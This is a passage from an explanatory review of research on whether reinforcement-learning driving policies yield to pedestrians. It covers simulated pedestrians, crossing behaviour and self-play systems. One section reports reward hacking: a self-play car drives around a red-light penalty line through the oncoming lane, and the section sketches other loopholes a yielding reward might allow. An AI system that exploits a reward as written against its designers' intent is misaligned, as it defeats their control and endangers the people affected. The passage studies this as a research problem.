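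*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, by Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, uses nearly the same scenario, but at the heaviest level 40% of people cross unexpectedly. The car learns by trial and error in the simulator, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The table shows results from 100 drives at each level with the large van.

| Training method | Collisions with 10 / 25 / 50 pedestrians | Timeouts with 10 / 25 / 50 pedestrians |
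|---|---|---|
| Offline: implicit Q-learning | 1% / 5% / 3% | 3% / 2% / 6% |
| Offline: conservative Q-learning | 0% / 3% / 0% | 39% / 31% / 58% |
| Offline: behavioral PPO | 4% / 6% / 9% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Trial and error: PPO | 1% / 5% / 5% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings. With 50 pedestrians it hit nobody, but failed to get through in more than half of its drives. Behavioral PPO starts by copying the recorded driving and improves on it in small steps. It never ran out of time, but hit the most people.

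Asodia and colleagues tested nine combinations of training method and reward. On average across these combinations and the three traffic levels, replacing the smaller vehicle with the van raised collisions from 5% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Timeouts rose from 2% to 18%. Hiding the pedestrian more completely mainly made cars get stuck, an effect that collision rates don't measure.

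Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah also removed parts of their reward. Three rules give safety more weight, one when a pedestrian is on the road straight ahead, one when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and one when a vehicle hides the crosswalk. When they kept only the rule for a pedestrian straight ahead, the car hit someone in 89% to 98% of drives.

The near-certain collisions came largely from a reward that favored speed too heavily, so they aren't strong evidence that the reward has to cover hidden crosswalks. Three other rules raise the weight given to speed, and two of them apply when the crosswalk is clear. When the researchers removed those two along with the crosswalk and hidden-crosswalk rules, collisions fell to between 6% and 21%. They removed the crosswalk and hidden-crosswalk rules together, so the test can't show how much each one contributes.

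Even the best results here are imprecise, since five collisions in 100 drives are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The van in this scenario also always stands beside a zebra crossing, a clue that many real streets don't provide. A car can learn to slow for a van beside a crossing and still drive at full speed past one in the middle of a block. The speed cap near hidden spots described earlier would still apply there.

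The policy acts on the current image, so it has no record of a pedestrian once she disappears behind the van. Asodia and colleagues acknowledge that their system retains little information about what happened earlier. They don't report separate results for people who were visible before the van hid them, so it isn't clear whether seeing someone walk behind it helped the car at all.

### Slowing early or braking late

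A car can avoid hitting a hidden pedestrian by approaching slowly or by braking hard once the pedestrian appears. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviors separately in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their driving models plan a path from camera images. The models receive additional training by imitating a rule-based expert rather than through reinforcement learning, but the task is the same.

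The team built 3D reconstructions of recorded streets and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who appears 1.1 to 2.0 seconds before impact. The expert slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before it reaches the parked vehicle. From that speed, with a reaction delay of half a second and a final gap of 1 meter, the braking needed is

braking = 8 / (4 × TTC − 3)

which ranges from 1.6 m/s² at 2.0 seconds to 5.7 m/s² at 1.1 seconds. A car that approaches as slowly as the expert can therefore stop in every test.

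After five rounds of the extra training, a model called ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path in 76.5% of scenes, up from 39%. Most of the improvement came from slowing before the pedestrian appeared. The score for this rose from 30% to 63%, while the score for braking harder afterward rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%.

Every scene had a matching version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When the researchers left these pedestrian-free scenes out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94%, but the car's progress in them fell to 22%, compared with 67% for a model trained with them. The car had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, so testing it only in scenes with pedestrians would have made it look like the better driver.

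The researchers then put ReCogDrive in a full-size vehicle on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model got past safely in one of five trials and the retrained model in four of five. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large in the retrained model's favor would occur about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging, but there were too few trials to settle much. The speeds were consistent with the simulated results. The retrained car never came to a complete stop, but it was typically doing 10 km/h when the dummy appeared, instead of 14, which left it 3.6 seconds instead of 1.9.

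### Pedestrians who change their minds

A car must be ready for a pedestrian to appear, and also for what she does next, because she may not keep walking. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) simulated a car approaching a parked obstacle at 36 km/h, with a pedestrian hidden behind the obstacle. She either hesitates, suddenly speeds up, turns back, stops midway or rushes out at the last moment.

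A car trained with PPO and given a memory of its recent observations hit the pedestrian in 27.5% of 600 runs. It never hit pedestrians who rushed out, so its average collision rate across the other four pedestrian behaviors was about 34%. Chen and colleagues found that the car followed almost the same path no matter when the pedestrian appeared. Its successful runs took 4.2 seconds, with almost no variation, while those of the team's own planner took 8.7 seconds.

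The car hit 0% of the pedestrians who rushed out because it got past them, not because it yielded. The simulation makes this easier because these pedestrians start moving when the car is 10 to 15 meters away, so a faster car leaves them less time to reach its path. A rule-based car that always slowed near the obstacle hit them in 87% of runs. On a real street, a child chasing a ball can run out when the car is at any distance, so this result shouldn't be taken as a reason to speed up.

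Chen and colleagues' own planner doesn't learn from rewards. It maintains a belief about whether someone is behind the obstacle and chooses actions by simulating what might follow. If it sees nobody, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = (old belief × chance of missing her) / (old belief × chance of missing her + 1 − old belief)

Suppose the planner estimates a 20% chance that a pedestrian is present, and the camera then detects no one. If the camera has a clear view and would miss a pedestrian only 5% of the time, the estimate drops to 1.2%. If an obstacle blocks the view completely, the camera would always miss a pedestrian, so the estimate should stay at 20%. In one test without a safeguard for this, the estimate fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian when she emerged.

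The table shows how often the planner hit someone, depending on how likely it initially thought it was that a person was there.

| Pedestrian's behavior | Initial belief 0% | Initial belief 20% | Initial belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes out | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Stops midway | 96% | 31% | 1% |
| Speeds up | 83% | 44% | 15% |
| Turns back | 57% | 22% | 8% |
| Hesitates | 39% | 3% | 3% |

Planning for a pedestrian who might appear almost eliminates collisions with people who rush out or stop midway. It works less well for people who speed up or turn back, because the car has already detected them but mispredicts their movement. To handle this, the planner also simulates pedestrians who suddenly surge, reverse or freeze. When most of its simulated futures included such changes, the collision rate with people who sped up fell from 19% to 2%, but the average time to get through rose from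 7.7 to 10.4 seconds.

The comparison favors the planner because the pedestrian movements it plans for closely match those in the test. The pedestrians are also unusually fast, with top speeds of 14 to 29 km/h. Chen and colleagues tested only one learned policy, so its failures don't show how well a better-trained policy would do. The differences in results between pedestrian behaviors are therefore more informative than the ranking of the methods.

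### Five causes of failure

The studies point to five ways a car can fail to yield. A collision often has more than one cause, because a person who appears too late for a fast car to stop may still appear early enough for a slower one.

| Cause | Studies that tested it |
|---|---|
| The car sees the person too late | Asodia and colleagues; Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah; Luo and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
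| The car is already going too fast | Luo and colleagues measured speed when the person appeared; Aryan and colleagues measured it near people crossing |
| The car misreads what the person will do | Aryan and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| The person stops or turns back midway | Chen and colleagues |
| A second person follows behind the first | None separately |

Some pedestrians appear too late for a driving policy to avoid hitting them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a study of cars trained among copies of themselves, the only pedestrian collision happened when the simulator placed a person on the road just ahead of the car. In most of the hidden-pedestrian failures above, though, the car could have stopped if it had approached more slowly.

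There is less evidence about people who stop or turn back. In *Animating Vehicles Risk-Aware Interaction with Pedestrians Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tsai and Wong (2025) also trained a car among pedestrians who stop abruptly or change direction. They report that the car could interact with these pedestrians safely, but they support this with animated examples rather than collision rates.

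The largest gap is the case of a second pedestrian following the first. In the earlier example of a close pass, the car crosses the woman's path at 18 km/h, a sixth of a second after she clears it. If a friend had been walking a meter behind her, the car would have hit the friend. The first pedestrian can also hide the second from the camera, and a stopped car may start moving as soon as the first is clear.

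The tests with 50 pedestrians probably include such cases, but the published results don't separate them. In an example drive from Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, the car stopped at a crosswalk and then briefly started forward while people were still on it. A similar example from Asodia and colleagues had no false start. Tests with one pedestrian per encounter, such as those of Trumpp and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues, can't detect this failure.

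## How closely do simulated pedestrians behave like real ones?

The collision rate in a simulator depends on how the simulated pedestrians behave as well as on how the car drives. A policy that never hits anyone may drive well, or it may have been tested only with pedestrians who wait until the road is clear. To tell which, researchers need to compare how simulated pedestrians cross with how real people do.

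### How people decide to cross

People are more likely to cross when the approaching car will take longer to reach them. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) used data from a virtual-reality laboratory at the University of Leeds, where participants walked across a virtual road between two approaching cars. The cars drove 3 or 5 seconds apart at 25 or 30 mph (40 or 48 km/h). The second car braked to let the participant cross in some trials and kept its speed in others.

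In the study's regression, each extra second of gap multiplied the odds of crossing by about 22 when the second car kept its speed. A pedestrian who crosses in a 3-second gap one time in ten would therefore cross in a 4-second gap about seven times in ten.

Participants also accepted more gaps when the cars were going faster, even though the time available was the same. One explanation is that people respond to how quickly a car seems to grow as it approaches. In radians per second, this is roughly

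growth rate = car width / (speed × time to arrival²)

When a car 2 meters wide is 3 seconds away, the angle it fills in a pedestrian's view grows by 1.14 degrees per second at 40 km/h and 0.95 at 48 km/h. The faster car looks less threatening because it is farther away, but it needs more road to stop and would hit harder.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that people accept smaller gaps in traffic the longer they have waited. Some step out, decide that the gap is too short and go back to the curb. Others run or step backward when a car gets too close. In heavy traffic on wide roads, people often cross one lane at a time.

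People also look for signs that a car will let them cross. In a controlled experiment that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, participants set off sooner when the car approached slowly, and when it stopped 8 meters short of the crossing instead of 4. A driving policy can stop the car farther back by braking only slightly harder. A car at 48 km/h that starts to brake 40 meters from the crossing must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² to stop 4 meters short and at 2.8 m/s² to stop 8 meters short.

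In the Leeds experiment, the yielding car braked at 2.3 m/s², and most crossings began either before it had clearly slowed or well after. Crossings counted as early if they began before the car had slowed to two-thirds of its original speed, which takes 1.9 seconds of braking from 48 km/h. People who crossed early walked about 0.19 m/s faster than those who crossed late. At 1.4 m/s instead of 1.2, a person clears a 3.5-meter lane 0.4 seconds sooner, which only slightly compensates for a short gap.

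In *Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning*, Dang (2026) put a human driver and a human pedestrian on the same virtual street. Whether the pedestrian crossed depended most on the distance to the car and the car's acceleration. Whether the driver yielded also depended heavily on that distance and on the pedestrian's walking speed.

Virtual reality lets researchers repeat an encounter without putting anyone in danger, but people may take more chances when nothing can hurt them. In a later paper from Leeds, Wang and colleagues list other weaknesses of their earlier experiments. Participants always started from a standstill at the curb and met similar cars many times, and the cars followed a preset program instead of reacting to them.

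### From fixed paths to pedestrians that seek a collision

The simplest simulated pedestrian follows a fixed path at a constant speed and ignores the car. It never hesitates, hurries or turns back, so a driving policy can learn exactly where it will be. A pedestrian with a gap rule crosses only if the car is far enough away. The scripted pedestrian of Trumpp and colleagues, for example, sets off only if it perceives the car as at least 3 seconds away. Real people don't share a single cutoff, and after a long wait the same person may accept a gap she refused earlier.

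Social-force models treat a pedestrian as if physical forces acted on her, with her destination pulling her forward and nearby people and vehicles pushing her away. If each push depends only on distance, the result can be absurd. In Dang's example, a pedestrian's nearest neighbor pushes her toward an approaching car because the car is farther away and pushes less. Dang's own version also accounts for speed and direction, so the approaching car pushes harder than a neighbor who is walking away.

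In *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis criticize a related group of geometric models for making people too competent. Everyone in these models calculates an ideal collision-free path and assumes everyone else reasons the same way.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, measured how often pedestrians run by CARLA's default rule-based controller, the AI walker, gave way to a turning car. These pedestrians gave way less than 20% of the time, whatever the car's speed and distance. In drone recordings of real intersections, people gave way more than 80% of the time when they were almost standing still 3 to 5 meters from the car, but less than 20% of the time when they were walking briskly and the car was more than 13 meters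 away.

Researchers can also train a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. Pu and colleagues' Suicidal Pedestrian, for example, is rewarded for colliding with a car. This kind of training can expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. But the resulting collision rate is a poor guide to daily driving, because hardly any real pedestrians are trying to get hit. The simulated pedestrian may also step out so late that no car could stop, and those collisions aren't evidence of a bad policy.

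### Learning from recorded near-misses

Pu and colleagues trained models of a pedestrian and a driver together, starting from 336 near-misses in the drone recordings. In each near-miss, the time to collision, measured along curved paths, fell below 5 seconds. They then continued training in the CARLA simulator, with a penalty of 200 for a collision and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. They used the finished models to generate about 198,000 encounters between pedestrians and cars turning right.

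The generated encounters closely resembled the recordings. The lowest time to collision in an encounter had a median of 2.01 seconds in both sets. On 67 recorded encounters kept out of training, the simulated paths were off by an average of 7 centimeters, compared with 2.1 meters for a social-force model. An error of 2 meters, the width of a car, can turn a collision into a miss.

Viewers with a background in transportation also rated the realism of short videos from 1 to 5. The team kept ratings from 44 viewers, who on average scored the generated and real encounters almost the same and CARLA's default behavior about 1.6 points lower. CARLA controlled both the car and the pedestrian in its videos, so this gap doesn't measure the pedestrian's realism alone.

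The training data limits how this simulated pedestrian can be used. All the generated encounters involve right turns at two simulated intersections, and the published analysis of risk covers only cars moving at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h). Every recording was of a near-miss, so the model could learn how people get out of danger, but not how often they avoid it by waiting at the curb. A manufacturer could use it to test how a car handles a near-miss, but not to estimate how many the car will have.

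### Giving simulated pedestrians human limits

A simulated pedestrian can also learn to cross the road by reinforcement learning, with limits on its vision and movement like those of a person. If the limits and the reward are realistic, the pedestrian should sometimes hesitate or hurry without being programmed to.

Wang and colleagues at Leeds tested three versions of a simulated pedestrian. One had noisy vision and a dislike of looming cars, another had to spend effort on walking and could change speed only with each step, and the third had all of these limits. The full version reproduced 13 of the 19 patterns in the virtual-reality data, including all six about whether people accepted a gap or crossed before the car had slowed. Each partial version reproduced only two of those six. The model matched the data partly because the researchers fitted its settings to each participant's own crossings.

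The later Leeds study gave a simulated driver similar limits and compared both learners with recordings from a real zebra crossing without signals. The version with limits on both sight and movement again came closest to the recordings. Wang and colleagues also let the simulated pedestrian choose where to look, because people walking toward a crossing don't watch the car the whole time.

The 2026 model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues covers a wider range of behavior. Its simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 meters away, and misjudges their distance. A filter turns these noisy readings into estimates of position, speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds the pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. Any change of action takes effect about 0.35 seconds later.

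It learns through PPO, with this reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | up to +5 |
| Collision with a vehicle | −120 |
| Vehicle comes within 3 meters | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |

Suppose no safe gap appears. A pedestrian that stays at the curb for the full 60 seconds loses 12 points. Ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties, crossing scores better on average if

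45 − 165 × collision risk > −12

which holds for any risk below about 35%. Few real people would accept anything close to that to avoid giving up on a crossing.

Wang and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes in CARLA. Their simulated pedestrian crossed in 82.3%, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2%, and was hit by a vehicle in the other 7.5%. Under the same conditions, vehicles hit CARLA's AI walker in 23.3% of 2,000 episodes. The difference is far too large to be chance, but both collision rates are much higher than in real life. At 7.5%, someone who crossed ten times a day would be hit about five times a week.

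The traffic explains part of this. The researchers turned off yielding to pedestrians, so vehicles slowed only for traffic lights and other vehicles, and the pedestrian couldn't see the lights. The 7.5% therefore measures how well the pedestrian avoids collisions when vehicles don't yield to it. In a second setting with slower, lighter traffic that yielded much more, the pedestrian's collision risk was already low before retraining.

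In heavier traffic, the Aalto pedestrian hesitated, turned back and crossed in stages more often, as people do. It was also more likely to cross when cars would take longer to reach it and, for the same arrival time, when they were moving faster. But most of these comparisons test only whether the model's behavior changes in the same direction as people's, not whether it crosses at the same moment or as often.

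The test of impatience is weaker than it looks, because a pedestrian that never grew impatient would produce the same result. The researchers presented the same gap repeatedly and found that the cumulative share of runs in which the pedestrian had accepted it kept rising. With a constant 5% chance of accepting each gap, a pedestrian would have crossed in 64% of runs after 20 gaps. The test would demonstrate impatience only if the chance of accepting each new gap rose.

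The model also covers only marked crosswalks and one pedestrian at a time, and it doesn't represent how people act when their view is blocked, so it can't yet replace the jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians in the tests described earlier. Its designers chose the rewards by hand, and a different penalty for a near miss could produce a noticeably bolder or more timid pedestrian.

### How the choice of pedestrian changes the car's score

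For a car to hit a crossing pedestrian, she has to step out in front of it, the car has to fail to avoid her, and she has to fail to get out of the way:

collision rate = chance she steps out × chance the car fails × chance she fails to escape

Suppose a policy fails to avoid 2% of people who step out at short notice. The same policy will have different collision rates in simulation depending on how the simulated pedestrian behaves. The rate is 2% if she always steps out and never reacts, 0.1% if she steps out one time in ten and gets clear in half of the cases where the car fails, and zero if a gap rule keeps her at the curb whenever a car is close.

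Most kinds of simulated pedestrian can distort the result in either direction.

| Simulated pedestrian | Can make the car look safer because | Can make the car look less safe because |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | she is easy to predict | she never gets out of the way |
| Gap rule | she never knowingly steps out at short notice | she may not react once she is on the road |
| Social force | she moves aside for nearby cars | a crowd can push her toward the car |
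| CARLA's AI walker | she follows simple rules that a policy can learn | she rarely gives way |
| Trained to collide | she may exploit one weakness and leave others hidden | she seeks out the car |
| Learned from near-misses | she takes evasive action as people do | every encounter is already dangerous |
| Learned with human limits | she may wait or retreat when traffic is heavy | she may accept more risk than a real person |

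The distortion is more serious when researchers also train the car with the same simulated pedestrians. A car trained with people who always wait may learn that it never needs to brake, as the early cars of Crosato and colleagues did. A car trained with people who walk at a constant speed may pass close behind them, which is dangerous if a real person stops or turns back. Researchers can check for this by testing the trained policy with kinds of pedestrian that were not used in training. Aryan and colleagues did a limited version of this test by swapping scripted and learned pedestrians. A policy that does well with only one kind of pedestrian has probably learned that kind's habits rather than how to yield.

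### Would people cross more boldly in front of a car that always stops?

Even an accurate model of today's pedestrians could become outdated if people behave differently around self-driving cars. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball describes crossing the road as a game of "crosswalk chicken", in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first but would rather wait than collide. People often wait because they can't be sure that the driver has seen them and will stop. If they know that a self-driving car will stop, they lose that reason to wait, and the car may have to stop for everyone who wants to cross.

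In its simplest form, a person gains by stepping out if

chance the car fails to stop < benefit of going first / harm of being hit

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting a few seconds, a pedestrian should step out only if she believes the car would fail to stop less than once in a million times. Few people would trust an unknown human driver that much, but they might come to trust a car with a long record of stopping. They could then step out more often, which would reduce the safety gain or even reverse it. If a new car is half as likely to hit each person who steps out, but three times as many people step out, collisions rise by half.

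Some evidence suggests that reassurance makes people bolder. When Wang and colleagues continued training the simulated Aalto pedestrian in traffic that yielded more, it hesitated less, turned back less often and walked straight across more often. The traffic was also slower and lighter, so yielding may not have caused the whole change.

The Leeds experiment tested real people. Some of the yielding cars displayed a cyan light, which participants knew meant the car was yielding. Among people who waited for the car to slow, those who saw the light set off about 0.6 seconds sooner. This was a sensible response because the car really was stopping, so the result doesn't show whether people would force a car to stop.

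Recordings from real streets suggest the opposite. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared near-misses in six American cities, some involving a self-driving test vehicle with conspicuous sensors and others an ordinary car. Pedestrians' walking speed averaged 1.08 m/s near the test vehicles and 1.28 m/s near ordinary cars.

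The team then trained a separate simulated pedestrian on each set of recordings and generated 29,934 encounters with each. The pedestrian gave way in 46% of cases with the test vehicles and 37% with ordinary cars. Pu and colleagues interpret this as greater caution around automated vehicles, perhaps because people aren't sure how the vehicles will behave.

The slower walking is hard to interpret, because people who trust a car have less reason to hurry. In the Leeds experiment, people walked very slightly slower when the light signalled that the car was yielding. The yielding percentages come from the trained models rather than from counts of what people did, and the model for test vehicles was trained on only 411 recorded encounters.

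Using near-misses also leaves out the encounters that matter most to Millard-Ball's argument. If someone steps out confidently and the car brakes early, there may be no near-miss to record. And people who are unsure what a test vehicle will do can't show how they would behave after years of watching such cars stop. If Millard-Ball is right, pedestrians will behave differently as they get used to a policy, and its developers will have to update their simulated pedestrians to match.

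## Does training on far more simulated driving teach a car to yield?

Trumpp and colleagues trained their car on 8,000 encounters, and Mokhtari and Wagner used 450 episodes. Some recent systems train on the equivalent of decades or even thousands of years of driving. They use self-play, in which copies of the learned policy also control the other road users. The simulated traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to write rules for how other drivers behave.

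Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, where one side's win is the other's loss. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that driving is different because road users have separate goals but also need shared conventions. A policy trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. At a crossing, the most important convention is who goes first. Nobody gets hit if pedestrians always wait for cars, or if cars always wait for pedestrians, so a penalty for collisions doesn't by itself teach a car to yield.

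### How Gigaflow works

Much of this research builds on Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues developed at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The simulator is this fast because its world is so simple, with flat polygons for roads and moving rectangles for road users. It runs 38,400 of these worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy receives a list of nearby positions, sizes and speeds. According to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any on-board sensors can supply this kind of privileged state. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from images instead.

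The policy learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO). It earns reward for reaching waypoints and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and driving roughly. Each road user draws its own weights for most of these terms at the start of an episode. For example, the collision penalty is

penalty = w + 0.1 × speed in m/s, with w between 0 and 3

Some simulated drivers therefore have a strong reason to avoid a crash, while others have little, and a few drive against traffic. Each driver's policy accounts for its own weights but can't observe anyone else's weights or destination. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. A car learns to leave room for mistakes because it would keep crashing if it relied on other drivers to behave well.

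This reward puts less value on time than the one Trumpp and colleagues used. With the highest collision weight, the car loses 4 points for a crash at 36 km/h and about 0.006 points for standing still for a second, since it misses a small reward for moving and discounting shrinks the reward for the next waypoint. Saving one second is therefore worth about 0.15 percentage points of collision risk, compared with 1 percentage point in their reward. But no term in this reward depends on who goes first.

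### Pedestrians in Gigaflow's training and tests

Gigaflow's training includes only rough stand-ins for pedestrians. Its simulated road users are between 0.8 and 7 meters long. About 3% are less than a meter long, and the smallest take up about as much space as a person. The same policy that drives the cars controls these small road users, and they move like tiny cars, so they can't step sideways. They also start on the road and lose reward for leaving it. The car therefore gets almost no practice with someone standing on a sidewalk who might step off.

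The tests use other kinds of pedestrians. In CARLA, they follow scripts, and some dart into the road as the car approaches. In nuPlan, a set of tests built from recorded drives, pedestrians repeat their recorded paths whatever the car does. The table shows pedestrian collisions on three sets of CARLA routes. The paper doesn't give a unit for these figures.

| Driver | Leaderboard routes | LAV routes | Longest6 routes |
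|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Best rule-based driver | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gigaflow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Gigaflow hit far fewer pedestrians than CARLA's built-in driver, but the best rule-based driver did at least as well. Gigaflow's higher overall scores came from other parts of the test, such as completing more of each route.

In CARLA, 20% of Gigaflow's recorded faults were collisions with pedestrians or cyclists who darted off the sidewalk and didn't react when the car tried to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could prevent these collisions only by overfitting to that type of scenario. But slowing down wherever someone could emerge would make a car safer both in the test and on real streets, where most adults would try to get out of the way but a child might not.

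In the best-known result, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. However, every road user in that test was at least 2 meters long, so none was the size of a pedestrian. The other road users were also copies of the same policy, with weights set for cautious driving. The result shows that these cars rarely hit each other, but it provides no evidence about whether they yield to pedestrians.

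### A self-play car at a crosswalk

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen at the University of Tartu, directly tests whether a driving policy yields to pedestrians. The researchers followed Gigaflow's approach on a smaller scale, using a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their car. The policy they tested at crosswalks had trained on 57 years of simulated driving, less than 1% of Gigaflow's total.

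The reward has no term for yielding to pedestrians. During training, pedestrians cross along fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere, and never react to cars. The policy receives no label for which objects are people, so it has to infer that from their size and speed.

Sisask and colleagues built 64 scenarios in which a pedestrian waits at a crosswalk. The car stopped for the pedestrian in 39% of them. They then repeated the scenarios with the pedestrian walking across on a fixed path.

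| What the car did | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove across behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove across in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

The car stopped more often for someone standing still than for someone walking. A plausible explanation is that pedestrians in training never stop partway, so the car can predict when the space behind a walking person will be clear. It is harder to predict when someone at the curb will start to cross.

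The same policy hit only one pedestrian in all its CARLA tests, and its collision figures of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01 are about as good as Gigaflow's. A car can therefore have an excellent collision record in CARLA and still cut in front of about one in seven people on a crosswalk. Gigaflow may yield more reliably, but we can't tell that from its collision figures.

The 15% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 64 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of crossings, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

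### Does passing behind someone count as yielding?

Sisask and colleagues report that the car yielded in 85% of the scenarios with a walking pedestrian, but they count passing behind the pedestrian as yielding. If only stopping counts, the car yielded in 14%. The violation rate is therefore 15% under their definition and 86% under the stricter one.

It is reasonable to count some of these passes as yielding. If a driver slows down early and passes well behind a pedestrian who is nearly at the far curb, the pedestrian doesn't have to change pace or path. A full stop would delay the car without helping anyone.

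But as in the close pass described earlier, this is safe only if the pedestrian keeps walking. If she trips or turns back when the car is 10 meters away, the car can still stop in time at 20 km/h but not at 40 km/h. The simulated pedestrian can't trip, turn back or hurry, so neither the training nor the test penalizes a pass that would frighten a real person.

A reasonable definition would count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding only if the car could have stopped at every moment until the pedestrian cleared its path, and then left a comfortable gap. The 71% figure combines all the passes, however close or fast, so the car's yielding rate under this definition would be somewhere between 14% and 85%.

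### A loophole at red lights

Adding a reward for yielding, the obvious remedy, could lead to reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written without doing what the designer intended. The Tartu car did this at red lights. In the simulator, each red light is a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and the car loses reward for crossing it. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the car sometimes moved into that lane, drove around the line and went through the red light without a penalty.

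Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16% of them to this trick. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts that as a violation, but the training reward did not.

A loosely written yielding reward could have similar loopholes:

- If the car loses reward for entering a crosswalk while someone is on it, it can speed up to get there before she steps off the curb. The most self-interested car in Crosato and colleagues' tests sped up in this way, although its reward had no such rule.
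- If the penalty applies only within 2 meters of a pedestrian, the car can swerve around her through the oncoming lane.
- If the reward is for stopping at the line, the car can stop briefly and then drive on while she is still crossing.

More training gives a policy more opportunities to find a loophole, but the policy won't necessarily use one. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, even though it trained on far more driving than Sisask and colleagues' system, with what they believe was a very similar red-light rule. They don't know why the two systems differ.

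Yielding is also harder to define than running a red light. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to determine automatically whether a car has yielded to another vehicle at a stop line. It would be even harder to determine this for a pedestrian who hesitates at the curb.

### Driving among strangers

Self-play can teach cars to avoid collisions without teaching them which car should yield. Sisask and colleagues simulated 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should have given way to a car on a main road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. When the researchers hid the line that marks which car should yield, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

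Copies of the same policy can resolve such encounters because they have learned the same habits. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies through self-play, then tested them with different drivers in 1,000 difficult scenes taken from recorded traffic.

The policy caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many among rule-based drivers that follow their lanes and keep a safe distance, and this number didn't fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The policy did worst among cars that replayed recorded human drives and so couldn't react to it.

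Pedestrians in this benchmark also repeat recorded paths, and the results don't show how often the car yielded to them. But the same problem could easily arise at a crossing. Suppose going first earns a car 1 point, waiting earns 0.9, and a collision costs 10. If neither side brakes once both have set off, going first scores better only if

chance the pedestrian also goes < (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.9%

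If simulated pedestrians almost always wait, the car learns to go first. If real pedestrians step out in 5% of such encounters, going first earns an average of 0.45 points, half as much as waiting, and the car hits one person in 20. Further training with the same simulated pedestrians can't correct this, because going first earns more with them.

Gigaflow's random weights and inattentive drivers address this problem by making the simulated traffic less predictable. Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective, but note that it takes enormous amounts of training and that someone still has to choose the range of behavior. Gigaflow's range includes reckless drivers but no pedestrians standing at the curb deciding whether to cross.

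### Training pedestrians alongside the car

A more direct solution is to give the simulation better pedestrians. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users follow the same rules of motion. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the TerraZero simulator to train cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different motion and rewards for each type. Aryan and colleagues had already trained one car alongside 12 pedestrians, but *SHRED* does this on a much larger scale.

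SHRED's pedestrians start at crosswalks or road edges. They can turn on the spot, stop instantly and move at up to 3 m/s. They lose reward for being on the road outside a crosswalk, which discourages jaywalking but doesn't prevent it. A car's basic collision penalty is 2 to 4 points, and it doubles if the car hits a pedestrian.

Doubling the penalty roughly halves the collision risk worth accepting to save a given amount of time, but it still doesn't reward the car for letting someone cross. The pedestrian also loses points in a collision, so both sides could learn that the pedestrian always waits.

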